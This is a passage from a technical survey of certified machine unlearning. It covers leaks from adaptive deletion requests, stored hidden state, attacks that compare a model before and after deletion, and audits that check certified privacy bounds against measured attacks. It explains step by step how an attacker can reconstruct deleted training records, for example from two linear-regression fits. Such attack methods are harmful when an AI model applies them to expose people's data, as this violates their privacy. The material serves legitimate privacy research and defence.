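The counterexamples don't apply if requests are independent of the published models. Chourasia and Shah accept this and note that Ginart and colleagues' original definition of deletion explicitly requires such independence, so their example doesn't settle whether that definition is sound. For requests fixed in advance, Chourasia and Shah's own definition also allows the retrained model as a reference. An existing certificate therefore keeps its meaning for someone who requests deletion because they have moved abroad, provided that nobody else's request depends on what the model revealed about that person.

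One can also question whether the leak is a failure of unlearning. In the four-number example, the harm began when the owner published an exact sum without privacy protection. People reacted to the sum in ways that left a visible pattern in the data, and no deletion algorithm that produces an accurate model of the remaining data can hide that pattern. But even if the owner caused the leak, the person who asked for deletion is still exposed.

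Certified unlearning needs less noise than DP because it protects only deleted records, so the model can be more accurate. An owner who wants protection against arbitrary adaptive requests has to add back much of that noise, which reduces accuracy. None of these papers measures how strongly real deletion requests depend on published models, so it is hard to say how often the extra noise would be worthwhile.

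### What the owner keeps between requests

Even when requests are independent, information about deleted records can survive in data that the owner stores but doesn't publish. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) introduced a distinction between a weaker guarantee, which covers only the published model, and a stronger one, which covers the algorithm's full internal state. After each deletion, the paper's method takes some gradient steps on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise before publishing the model.

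Under the weaker guarantee, the owner can keep a noise-free copy of the model and start from it at the next request. The error then levels off quickly. If each deletion moves the minimum by 1 and the gradient steps remove 90% of the distance to it, the error is 0.1 after the first deletion, 0.11 after the second and never more than 0.112. Under the stronger guarantee, the owner has to start from the noisy published model, so the steps must also remove the old noise.

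*Counterfactual Certification* measured how much computation the version without hidden state needed on the handwritten digits. For single-record requests at ε = 0.5, the method took 339 gradient steps for the first deletion and 344 for the fiftieth. Retraining took 610 steps, so each deletion needed more than half as much computation as retraining.

A hidden model can be dangerous because it may keep influencing many releases. Chourasia and Shah illustrate this with a system that publishes how many records have a certain property, with enough Laplace noise to hide a change of 1 at level ε. The system secretly stores the number of deleted records that had the property. At release j, it divides this number by j and adds the result, which is always between 0 and 1, to the published count. Every release therefore satisfies its certificate, although a deleted record can shift all later releases.

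The worst-case leakage of ε/j per release adds up to a total that grows without limit, but this doesn't mean an attacker can eventually identify the record, because the shifts shrink too fast. At ε = 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the attacker's advantage to about 0.57, even after infinitely many releases.

The example works if the system instead adds 1 to every later release when a certain deleted record had the property, and nothing otherwise. Each release still satisfies the certificate, but the shift no longer shrinks. An attacker who knows the remaining records can subtract the true counts and average the differences. With ε = 0.1, the advantage is at most 0.05 for one release, but it reaches about 0.74 after 1,000 releases and more than 0.999 after 10,000.

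No sensible owner would build this system on purpose, but storing old gradients, checkpoints or other partial results to speed up later deletions may create a similar channel by accident. For instance, the certificate for Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm doesn't cover the stored Hessian. This matrix still reflects deleted records after an update, because the owner computed it at the original weights, which those records had influenced.

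*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, by Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), applies the guarantee to everything the system keeps after a deletion, including models, statistics and training records, which is the most an attacker is assumed to obtain. For every dataset S, there must be a subset S′ that works for all forget sets F. What the system keeps after training on S and deleting F must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from what it would keep after training only on S′ without F. The usual formula then caps the attacker's advantage in telling these two cases apart.

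This definition is easier to satisfy for systems that store little. Lu and colleagues' algorithm for linear classification keeps only the training records it finds informative. If someone asks for a discarded record to be deleted, the owner doesn't have to do anything. Under the usual definition, the owner might still have to update the model, because retraining without that record could select different data.

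A guarantee under the weaker reference can still allow leakage if the attacker knows more than the system stores. Suppose a system discards record C because it already has the similar record A, and A's owner then asks for deletion. The system now has neither record, exactly as if it had trained on S′ without A, so ε is 0. But a system that had never received A would have kept C. An attacker who knows that C was in the original data and sees that it is missing can infer that the system once held a record like A.

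## Attackers who have also seen the original model

Suppose a data owner publishes the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which is 5. The person whose record is 8 then asks for deletion, and the owner publishes the new average, 4. Anyone who saved the first average can multiply each average by its number of records and subtract: 4 · 5 − 3 · 4 = 8. The unlearning was exact, so ε and δ are both 0, but the two averages together reveal the deleted record.

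### Why a certificate gives no bound here

A certificate limits how far the unlearned model's distribution can be from that of a reference model. An attacker who kept the original model sees both the original and the unlearned model. Two kinds of these pairs can be easy to tell apart even if the unlearned model has the same distribution in both.

Cohen and colleagues use a deliberately artificial algorithm to show that two releases can together reveal a deleted record that neither reveals alone. The algorithm first publishes a random bit string z, independent of the data. To delete a record x, it publishes z with the bits flipped wherever x has a 1. If z is 0110 and x is 1011, the second release is 1101. Each release on its own is uniformly random whatever the data, so ε is 0 for both, but the positions where they differ are exactly the positions of the 1s in x.

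*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) raises a similar objection to certified removal. A certificate allows the unlearned model to differ slightly from a retrained one, and this difference may leave it closer to the original model. An attacker who has the original can then tell the two apart by checking which is closer to it.

Certifying a whole sequence of releases doesn't protect a deleted record from an attacker who has seen a model trained on it. The sequence certificate in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* starts after the first deletion, so it leaves out the original model. It also compares each release with a model retrained on the data remaining at that point. If someone's record is the hundredth to be deleted, the first 99 releases and the retrained models they are compared with were all trained on that record. The certificate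 therefore doesn't limit what an attacker can learn about the record by comparing releases 99 and 100.

### Finding the deleted record

The concern dates from 2021, when Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, attacked pairs of models, each made up of an original model and a version retrained from scratch after a deletion. Their attacker tries to tell whether a record was deleted from the original training data or was never in it, and can query both models for the probability of each class. To learn how deletion affects these predictions, the attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data, retrains them without certain records, and fits a classifier to the resulting pairs of predictions.

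The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the smallest advantage that the best threshold can have at that area, 1 − √(2 · (1 − area)).

| Data and model | Original model only | Both models | Advantage with both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 | 0.82 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 | 0.51 |
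| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.496 | 0.511 | 0.01 |

The logistic regression and the decision tree had barely overfitted, and an attacker who saw only the original model learned nothing about membership, so the deletion itself caused the leak. On MNIST, by contrast, even an attacker who saw both models learned almost nothing.

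Each original model had 5,000 training records. For logistic regression, the attack's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.972 to 0.842 when the owner deleted ten records at once, because the combined changes partly masked the effect of each deletion. Publishing only the predicted label made the attack roughly as accurate as guessing, but Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to recover the probabilities through repeated queries.

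Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, defined a formal game for such attacks:

1. The owner draws a dataset and shows the attacker two random records from it.
2. The owner trains a model, and the attacker queries it.
3. The owner deletes one of the two records, chosen by a fair coin, and retrains.
4. The attacker queries the new model and guesses which record is gone.

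In this game, the attacker knows that a deletion took place but not which record the owner deleted. Gao and colleagues' attack picks the record whose loss rose more. They prove that for a model that minimises the training loss, the deleted record's loss rises by at least as much as the total loss of the other records falls. In the opening example with squared loss, the loss on 8 rises from 9 to 16, while the total loss on the other three falls from 11 to 8.

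The attack picked the right record 99.8% of the time for linear regression on two medical and housing datasets, an advantage of 0.996. For small neural networks on the same data, it was right 72% and 80% of the time. Each dataset has only about 500 records, so one record influences the model much more than it would in a large dataset.

### Reconstructing the deleted record

In Gao and colleagues' second game, the attacker has to reconstruct the deleted record, or something close to it, without seeing any candidates. They tested this on simple language models that store how often each sequence of two or three words occurs. After a deletion, the sequences in the deleted sentence become less probable. The attacker collects these sequences and joins them where they overlap. On a collection of about 42,000 sentences, this recovered 97.3% of deleted sentences exactly with three-word sequences and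 62% with two-word sequences.

Later work showed that an attacker can recover whole records from much less revealing models. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has the parameters of a linear regression before and after exact retraining, plus public data from the same population, but none of the training data.

Let β⁺ be the original weights, β⁻ the retrained weights, and X the matrix of all training inputs, including the deleted record's. Define C = XᵀX + λI, where λ is the penalty on large weights. Subtracting the equations that determine the two sets of weights gives

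C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) · x,

where x is the deleted input and y its target. The left side therefore points in the direction of x. If the model has a constant term, one entry of x is always 1, which fixes the scale.

Suppose the owner fits a line to the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7), and then deletes the last one. With λ = 0, the intercept and slope change from (−0.8, 2.2) to (0, 1). The matrix C has rows (4, 6) and (6, 14), and multiplying it by the original coefficients minus the new ones, (−0.8, 1.2), gives (4, 12). Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 3), so the deleted input was 3. That first entry, 4, is the new line's error on the deleted point. The new line predicts 3 there, so the target was 7.

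A real attacker doesn't know C but can estimate it from public data, because C reflects how the inputs vary in the population. Bertran and colleagues describe the resulting reconstruction as near-perfect for linear regression, although a standard membership attack on a single such model did little better than guessing.

For other losses, the attacker can approximate retraining by a Newton step, as Guo and colleagues' unlearning method does. To reverse the step, the attacker multiplies the change in the weights by the estimated Hessian. This gives roughly the gradient of the loss on the deleted record, from which the attacker can reconstruct the record. On logistic regressions with about 40,000 parameters, this attack produced close copies of deleted MNIST and Fashion MNIST images.

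*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the idea to deleting a whole class. The attacker trains their own models and uses the differences between those models' parameters to train a decision tree to predict which class the owner removed.

### A bound for both releases together

A bound on what the original and unlearned models together reveal requires the original model to be (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and the unlearning certificate to hold conditionally on that model. This means that, whatever original model the owner published, the unlearned model must be (ε₂, δ₂)-indistinguishable from a reference model that never used the deleted record.

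Compare an owner who trained on record x and deleted it with an owner who never had x but also publishes two models. The probability of a pair is the probability of the first model times that of the second given the first. For δ₁ = δ₂ = 0, the first factor differs between the two owners by at most e^(ε₁) and the second by at most e^(ε₂). Their product therefore differs by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂), and the usual formula gives

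advantage ≤ tanh((ε₁ + ε₂)/2).

If δ₁ and δ₂ are positive, the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-indistinguishable. The comparison assumes that an owner whose data never included x also publishes an update. If updates occur only after deletion requests, an update shows that someone requested deletion.

| First release | Second release | Cap with second model only | Cap with both models |
|---|---|---|---|
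| Exact, no DP | Certificate with ε₂ = 0.5 | 0.245 | None |
| DP, ε₁ = 2 | Certificate with ε₂ = 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.848 |
| DP, ε₁ = 0.5 | Certificate with ε₂ = 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.462 |
| DP, ε₁ = 0.5 | Retraining with fresh randomness | 0 | 0.245 |
| DP, ε₁ = 0.5 | None | Not applicable | 0.245 (first model only) |

The second condition is often easier to meet than the first. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm meets it because it draws its noise after the deletion request. Noisy fine-tuning meets it because its proof holds for any starting model. But neither method makes the original model private. The certificate for Langevin unlearning doesn't directly apply here, because its proof relies on the randomness of the original model, and this attacker has already seen that model.

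The same conditions limit the attacks above, in which the attacker must decide whether the owner deleted the target record or a different one. If the reference is retraining with DP, the overlap argument used earlier for swapped splits limits the attacker's advantage to at most 1 − e^(−(ε₁ + ε₂)) in both Chen and colleagues' and Gao and colleagues' settings, again for δ = 0. With ε₁ = 0.5 and exact retraining, an attacker in Gao and colleagues' game can be right at most 70% of the time.

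Chen and colleagues tested their attack on logistic regressions trained with DP before and after the deletion. At ε = 4.64, the attack's area under the curve fell from about 0.97 to 0.52. The bound still allows an advantage of 0.99 at that ε, so DP stopped this attack but might not stop others.

Heinzler and colleagues point out that an owner who trains with DP can prevent attackers from comparing models by never releasing a second one. Each person's protection then stays at ε₁, but the model has DP's usual loss of accuracy.

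### Noise that the owner reuses

The loss perturbation method of Guo and colleagues fails the second condition because the owner keeps the same random term b after every deletion. An attacker who has computed b from the original model and the training data, as described earlier, can predict the unlearned model exactly, but could not predict a model retrained with a fresh b. No finite ε₂ therefore holds once the attacker has the original model.

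In the opening example, the noise cancels if the owner reuses it after the deletion, however large it is. An average is the value w that minimises half the sum of squared differences from the data. If the owner adds b · w to this loss, where b is the noise, the minimum for the four numbers is at (20 − b)/4, and after the deletion it is at (12 − b)/3. With b = 2, the owner publishes 4.5 and then 3.33. The attacker calculates 4 · 4.5 − 3 · 3.33 and gets 8 again, up to rounding. If the owner drew a fresh value b′ for the second release, the attacker would get 8 − b + b′ instead.

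A similar attack works on logistic regression if the attacker knows the retain set. The attacker computes the gradient of the retain-set loss at both models and subtracts one from the other. The random term cancels, leaving the deleted record's contribution to the gradient plus the small residual that the noise was supposed to hide.

In the earlier example with 60,001 records and noise chosen for ε = 0.1, an attacker's advantage is at most about 0.11 with the original model alone and 0.009 with the unlearned model alone. With both models, the attacker can estimate the deleted record's contribution, which can have a length of up to 2, to within 0.167.

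### Records that stay in the training data

A deletion can also expose people who did not request it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with 23 records, of which ten are 0, twelve are 1 and one is a value w between 0 and 1. The median is 1. If an attacker who owns a record with value 1 deletes it, the median of the remaining 22 records (taking the lower of the two middle values) is w, which belongs to someone else.

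Because an exact median was arguably never private, Cohen and colleagues construct tasks for which a single DP release is accurate but repeated releases are unsafe. In one task, the system counts the values whose number of occurrences leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record changes this count by at most 1, so a little noise hides the change. The attacker contributes copies of every possible value, in multiples of three, then deletes two copies of each value in a chosen set. The count then equals the number of other people's records in that set. By repeating this for many sets, the attacker can reconstruct almost all the other records unless the noise is very large.

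The first measurements in ordinary machine learning were less alarming. Chen and colleagues tested their two-model attack on retained records and found areas under the ROC curve below 0.6, though still higher than for attacks using the original model alone.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes the privacy onion effect, an earlier finding by Carlini and colleagues that removing the records most vulnerable to membership inference makes some previously safe records vulnerable. The paper also reports a broader effect after retraining. On CIFAR-10, an existing attack correctly labelled 80.3% of retained records as members before the deletion and 90.9% afterwards. On three other image datasets, the share rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. These figures are true positive rates only, so they don't show how much the attacker's advantage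 grew. It may have grown less, or not at all, if the attack also labelled more non-members as members.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) introduced an attack on retained records that uses both the original and the unlearned model. The attacker requests the deletion of 5% of the training data, then measures how much confidence in a target image's correct label changes between the two models. Both models have memorised the retained images, so their confidence stays high on these and shifts more on images they have never seen. The table shows the accuracy of membership guesses, where 50% is chance. The last column gives the model's accuracy on new images before and after retraining.

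| Data and network | Original only | Retrained only | Both | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 83.2% → 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% | 81.3% → 67.1% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% | 92.8% → 92.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% → 89.7% |

The 14-point drop in accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly large for a loss of 5% of the data. The two training runs may have differed in some other way that helped the attacker. But on SVHN, accuracy hardly changed, and having both models still improved the attack by about 12 points.

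Fu and colleagues' attack, from May 2026, classifies records as deleted, retained or never used. On TinyImageNet, with SISA as the unlearning method, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Running a standard membership attack separately on the original and unlearned models and combining the answers worked less well, partly because it sometimes produced impossible combinations, such as a record that was absent from the original model's training data but present in the unlearned model's.

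Xue and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced their attack's accuracy against retrained models to between 51% and 53%, but it also lowered the models' own accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points. Fu and colleagues got a better balance between privacy and accuracy with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but dropout doesn't provide a proven bound on membership inference.

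Reusing noise exposes deleted records but can protect retained ones. Cohen and colleagues describe an owner who publishes a sum with DP noise and subtracts each deleted value from the published figure. The updates reveal nothing more about the people who remain than the first noisy sum did. Adding fresh noise after each deletion reveals more about them, because each release gives the attacker another independent measurement of the retained records. The table compares the guarantees after 20 separate deletions, if each noisy sum satisfies DP with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

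| Method | First record deleted | Record still in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract from the first noisy sum | Revealed exactly | ε = 0.1, cap 0.050 |
| New sum with fresh noise each time | ε = 0.1, cap 0.050 | ε = 2.1, cap 0.782 |
| Publish once and never update | ε = 0.1, cap 0.050 | ε = 0.1, cap 0.050 |

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition of unlearning that protects only the retained records. It requires that anyone with the first release and the deleted values be able to simulate all later releases without access to the remaining data. The subtraction method satisfies this definition, but the exact median doesn't.

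### Whether the earlier release should count

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the deleted person's exposure out of their definition. They argue that people should be free to make an informed decision to delete their data even if the update reveals it. They also treat the privacy of the first release as a separate choice that the owner makes before any deletion. An owner can't recall copies that other people have already saved, and requiring deletion to hide everything from those people would rule out some ordinary services, such as public notice boards, where readers may see a message before its author removes it.

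Gao and colleagues stress that deletion can make a record more vulnerable. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with logistic regression, the attacker could only guess until the owner deleted the record. Access to both models is also ordinary. Anyone who used an online model before the deletion may have saved its answers, and Xue and colleagues note that people who request deletion need both models to check that it worked. Someone who reads that unlearning was "certified" could reasonably expect that requesting deletion would not leave them worse off.

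Part of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes the attacker knows. In the opening example, an attacker who already knows the 2, the 4 and the 6 can compute the 8 from the first average alone. The joint bound assumes such an attacker, so the whole leak counts toward the first release and ε₂ is 0. An attacker who doesn't know the other values needs the second average to find the 8. A small ε₁ protects against both attackers. An owner who published the first model without DP can still make the comparison less precise by adding noise to the second, but can no longer obtain a worst-case bound for the pair.

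## Audits: measured attacks against the proven bounds

A certificate limits what any attacker can achieve. An auditor runs a real attack, measures its error rates and calculates the smallest ε that could allow them. If this value exceeds the certified ε, the proof or the code contains a mistake, or one of the assumptions doesn't hold. In one such audit, the split-request experiment described earlier, the measured leakage was three times the certified amount because the owner had treated dependent requests as independent.

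### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

Every attack on a certified model has to satisfy the two inequalities for the true and false positive rates. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, solve them for ε:

ε ≥ max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)},

where FNR is the false negative rate. Suppose an attacker examines 1,000 unlearned and 1,000 retrained models, misses 30% of the unlearned ones and wrongly flags 10% of the retrained ones. With δ = 0, the formula gives ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95.

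The true error rates may be higher than the measured ones, so an auditor uses the upper confidence limits of both rates. These are about 33% and 12% here, which reduces the lower bound on ε to 1.72 at 95% confidence. The attack therefore refutes a certificate with ε = 1 but is compatible with one with ε = 2.

An audit tries one attack on a few forget sets, so it cannot confirm a certificate that covers all attacks and all permitted forget sets. If the attack guesses at random, the audit gives a lower bound of zero on leakage even when the model leaks everything.

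### Guessing which batches the owner deleted

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited certified methods alongside popular ones that have no proof. For CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 images as candidates for deletion and kept the other 40,500 training images as a fixed retain set. Each run has four steps:

1. The auditor divides the candidates into equal batches and picks half of the batches at random.
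2. The auditor trains a network on the retain set and the chosen batches, then unlearns those batches.
3. The attacker looks at the network's confidence in the correct label of each candidate. They name some batches as deleted and equally many as never used, and may skip the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct answers.

To prepare, the attacker sees calibration runs in which the chosen batches are known, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each image's score.

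The retain set never changes, so under a certificate with δ = 0, two models that unlearned different batches are within 2ε of each other, like the swapped splits described earlier. The attacker's answer therefore satisfies *local differential privacy* at level 2ε, which means no answer is more than e^(2ε) times as likely under one choice of batches as under another. With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose half of them, so random guessing is right 5% of the time. If ε is 1, no attacker can be right more than e²/(e² + 19), or 28%, of the time.

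The auditor then rules out every ε under which the observed average score would have a probability below 5%. With six batches, ten perfect runs rule out any ε below 2.0, and 100 perfect runs rule out any ε below 3.2.

This calculation works only for δ = 0. For positive δ, the proof adds δ once for every possible answer. With 4,500 single-image batches, there are more than e^4000 possible answers, so even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the bound useless. But Gaussian noise never gives a finite ε at δ = 0, so the audit tests a stronger guarantee than the certificates provide.

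A shorter argument, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues don't use, avoids this problem. The reference model has never seen any of the batches, so an attacker who examines it can only guess. If guessing reaches a certain score with probability p, an attacker who examines the unlearned model can reach it with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. This bound includes δ only once and has no factor of 2. For audits with thousands of batches, it would roughly double the published bounds.

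### Results on neural networks

The table shows the lower bounds on ε. In the "separate classes" column, the forget set consists mostly of classes that are absent from the retain set. The last column is for a small language model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespeare roles, 33 of which were candidates for deletion.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
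|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning with model clipping | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Damped Newton step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Alternating ascent and descent (one setting) | 100 | 0 | 13.2 |

The figures for gradient ascent and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 come from the paper's text. Its main results table appears to list 79.5 and 86 under fine-tuning instead of gradient ascent. The text is probably right, since an appendix gives 79.8 and 86.2 for gradient ascent, but both methods leak heavily either way.

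Sarmasarkar and colleagues consider the damped Newton step the clearest success of their audit. It received the highest bound in the audit, and they read its certificate as requiring a convex loss, which this network doesn't have. The noise was fixed at 0.001 per weight, apparently not calculated for a target ε, so the result refutes any claim of a small ε at that noise level, but not the theorem. Raising the noise to 0.005 reduced the bound to 28.5 and test accuracy from 51% to 42%. At 0.01, the bound was 0.2, but accuracy was only 19%.

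For model clipping, the audit's bound stayed near zero even when the certified ε was 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. This is partly because the audit was small. With six batches and 100 runs, it could not have returned a value above 3.2 even if every answer had been correct.

The noise was also stronger than an ε of 100,000 suggests. Judging by its layers, the network has roughly 270,000 weights, so noise of 0.001 per weight adds up to a vector about 0.5 long, while the clipped weight vector was at most 0.225 long. The certificate has to cover an attacker who sees all the weights and knows which direction to check for the deleted data. The audit's attacker saw only the confidence scores, where that noise could hide the deleted data's effect.

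Another test suggests that the attack was weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cut the noise to 0.0001 and raised the clipping radius to 5, which invalidates the certificate. When the attacker scored each batch separately, the attack gave a bound of only 0.112 after the first noisy step. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe.

Rewind-to-delete also received only small bounds, but the network with 4% accuracy mentioned earlier had learned little that could leak.

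### An ε for the whole forget set

The value of 142.5 applies to about 2,250 deleted images together, not to each one. By the audit's formula, the attack needed to be right on only about 71% of the 3,000 images it answered on. Random guessing would almost never do so well on so many images, so the bound is very large. For a single image, odds of 71 to 29 require a probability ratio of only about 2.5, or e^0.9.

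The Shakespeare result for fine-tuning is much lower, at 16.1. The attack was right more often, about 88% of the time, but it gave answers for only 100 batches, so there was less evidence.

For the same models, the bound depends on how many answers the auditor asks for. For gradient ascent on random images, it rose from 17.5 with 100 answers to 90.1 with 2,000, then fell to 66.6 with 4,000 because the attacker had to include more uncertain cases. With batches of 500 images, the bound never exceeded 1.3.

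Dividing by the number of images doesn't give a per-record ε. Changing one random half of the candidates into another takes at most 4,500 single-image changes. If the two resulting models are at least 285 apart (twice 142.5), at least one of these changes must contribute 0.063 or more. The calculation doesn't show which image that is or how much more it might contribute.

### Convex tests with a known answer

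Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested simple convex models to find out how much of the gap came from the audit itself. They gave the attacker the weights and compared each unlearned model with the one the same method produces for an empty request, which avoids the factor of 2. One method clips a linear regression model and adds Gaussian noise. The other is Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step, applied to a cubic loss with a single weight.

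The published noise levels imply δ = 0.01, which the table uses to convert ε into advantages.

| Method | Certified ε | Cap on the advantage | Audited ε | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Clipping and noise | 5 | 0.99 | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| Newton step and noise | 5 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Newton step and noise | 100 | >0.99 | 2.33 | 0.82 |

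In the first row, the audit finds nearly all of the leakage. It measured an advantage of 0.20, and the best possible attacker has an advantage of 0.21 with a noise level of 0.376. The cap of 0.47 is higher because it uses only ε and δ, so comparing the audit with the cap makes it seem to miss more than half of the leakage. The noise levels imply that the proof allows a distance of 0.2 between the two models, and the error rates show that they were about that far apart.

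The audited ε is low because the attacker always chose the more probable history, which gave false positive and false negative rates of about 40% each. A more cautious attacker would answer "deleted" only if the model is at least e times as probable after a deletion as without one. That attacker would correctly identify 5.4% of unlearned models and wrongly flag 1.6% of the others. The attacker's advantage would be under 0.04, but the formula would give the full certified value, ln((0.054 − 0.01)/0.016), or about 1.

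For the Newton step, most of the gap comes from the proof. Sarmasarkar and colleagues searched for data and settings that would bring the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights as close to the theorem's limit as possible, but it reached only 22% of that limit. For logistic loss, the highest they found was 0.003%, and the audited ε was zero. An owner who relies on the theorem in that case adds about 30,000 times as much noise as the actual error requires.

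The number of trials also limits the ε that this audit can demonstrate. Even an attack that makes no mistakes in 100,000 trials of each kind supports a lower bound on ε of only 10.2. Clipping with a certified ε of 100 and the Newton step with a certified ε of 800 both reached this limit, so the audit can't distinguish between them.

However, the attacker's test cases in these trials were random draws from two Gaussian distributions, each fitted to 50 models, rather than separately trained models. The stated 95% confidence therefore covers the random draws but not errors in the fit.

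### Attacks tailored to each record

An attack that applies one rule to every record wastes information, because some images are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built U-LiRA, a separate attack for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models with the record and then unlearns it, and trains others without it. The attacker then fits a Gaussian to the record's confidence scores in each group and checks which Gaussian better matches the published model's score on that record. *WARP* (2025) describes U-LiRA as effectively an adaptive attack, because the shadow models use the same unlearning algorithm and settings as the target.

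Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on CIFAR-10 and produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method, deleting 200 images of one class each time. Against the two strongest methods, a standard attack that applies one rule to all records was right less than 55% of the time, an advantage of under 0.10. U-LiRA's advantage was two to three times as large. The unlearning methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, so a less demanding attack may be enough to compare methods, though not to measure how much they leak.

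The leakage varied widely between records, and every method made some deleted records easier to identify than before unlearning. Longer unlearning can also increase leakage. When Hayes and colleagues made a language model unlearn random strings, U-LiRA was least accurate after two passes through the data. By the tenth pass, it was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model now assigned those strings far lower probabilities than text it had not been trained on.

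*Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) compared several methods using U-LiRA and found the most leakage after plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does nothing to raise the loss on deleted records, so their loss stays unusually low. This finding is consistent with the large values in the CIFAR-100 audit.

U-LiRA's second group consists of retrained models, but a real attacker sees a model that has gone through unlearning whether or not it was ever trained on the target record. RULI, the attack in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025), therefore puts both groups of shadow models through unlearning. The attacker needs only the final model, not the original.

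They also chose their targets deliberately, using an ordinary membership attack to identify 600 CIFAR-10 images that networks memorise strongly. They then deleted such images together with well-protected ones. The table shows how many deleted records RULI identified at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Unlearning method | Random records | Vulnerable records in a mixed forget set | Protected records in the same set |
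|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning and fine-tuning (ℓ₁-sparse) | 1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Scrub, which trains the model to disagree with its old answers | 3% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Ascent and descent combined (NegGrad+) | 4% | 18.5% | 1.6% |

For gradient ascent, a true positive rate of 22.8% at a false positive rate of 1% suggests an ε of about ln(22.8) = 3.1 for the vulnerable group. This is not a valid lower bound, because 1% of a few hundred held-out records is only a few false positives, and the result comes from a single run with the best unlearned model.

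The choice of targets mattered more than the choice of attack. In a separate comparison over ten runs with Scrub, U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random records from one class and 8.6% of vulnerable records at a false positive rate of 1%. RULI detected 11.8% of the vulnerable records. Against the sparse method, RULI did no better than U-LiRA.

### What averages hide

Suppose an owner deletes 1,000 records and unlearning hides 990 of them perfectly, but an attacker can identify the other ten with certainty. The average advantage is 0.01 and the attacker is right 50.5% of the time, which most evaluations would count as successful unlearning even though ten people are fully exposed. The SWAP test has the same weakness if the attacker judges each record separately, because its result is still a single average.

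Triantafillou and colleagues addressed this in a 2023 competition in which 1,121 teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget some people's photographs. For each deleted photograph, the organisers tried many thresholds on the models' confidence and kept the highest ε from the formula above, then combined these values into a forgetting score. The values are estimates without a confidence level. Even if an attack made no mistakes on 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, the data would support an ε of at most 3.3 for that photograph.

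*When unlearning is free* (2025) used the competition's metric to test whether an owner can skip records with little influence, and found no discernible difference in forgetting quality. The result may hold for most skipped records, but the metric combines the values into one score, which could hide a few exposed ones.

Fu and colleagues point out that developers evaluating an unlearning method hope for a low attack score, while people studying privacy risks look for a high one. Developers therefore have little reason to improve a weak attack.

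In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that failed membership attacks do not show that a model has forgotten anything. Many attacks learn to separate training records from unseen ones, and auditors then apply them to deleted records, which may resemble neither group. Sun and colleagues instead estimate what share of the deleted records' internal features looks like those of unseen data, without training shadow models.

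Sun and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to attacks that never simulate unlearning. U-LiRA and RULI simulate it, so they can detect a deleted record by its unusually high loss. Sun and colleagues' measure treats deleted records as a mixture of the other two groups, which doesn't fit a record that unlearning has pushed outside both. The measure also gives no lower bound on ε, so it can't be used to refute a certificate.
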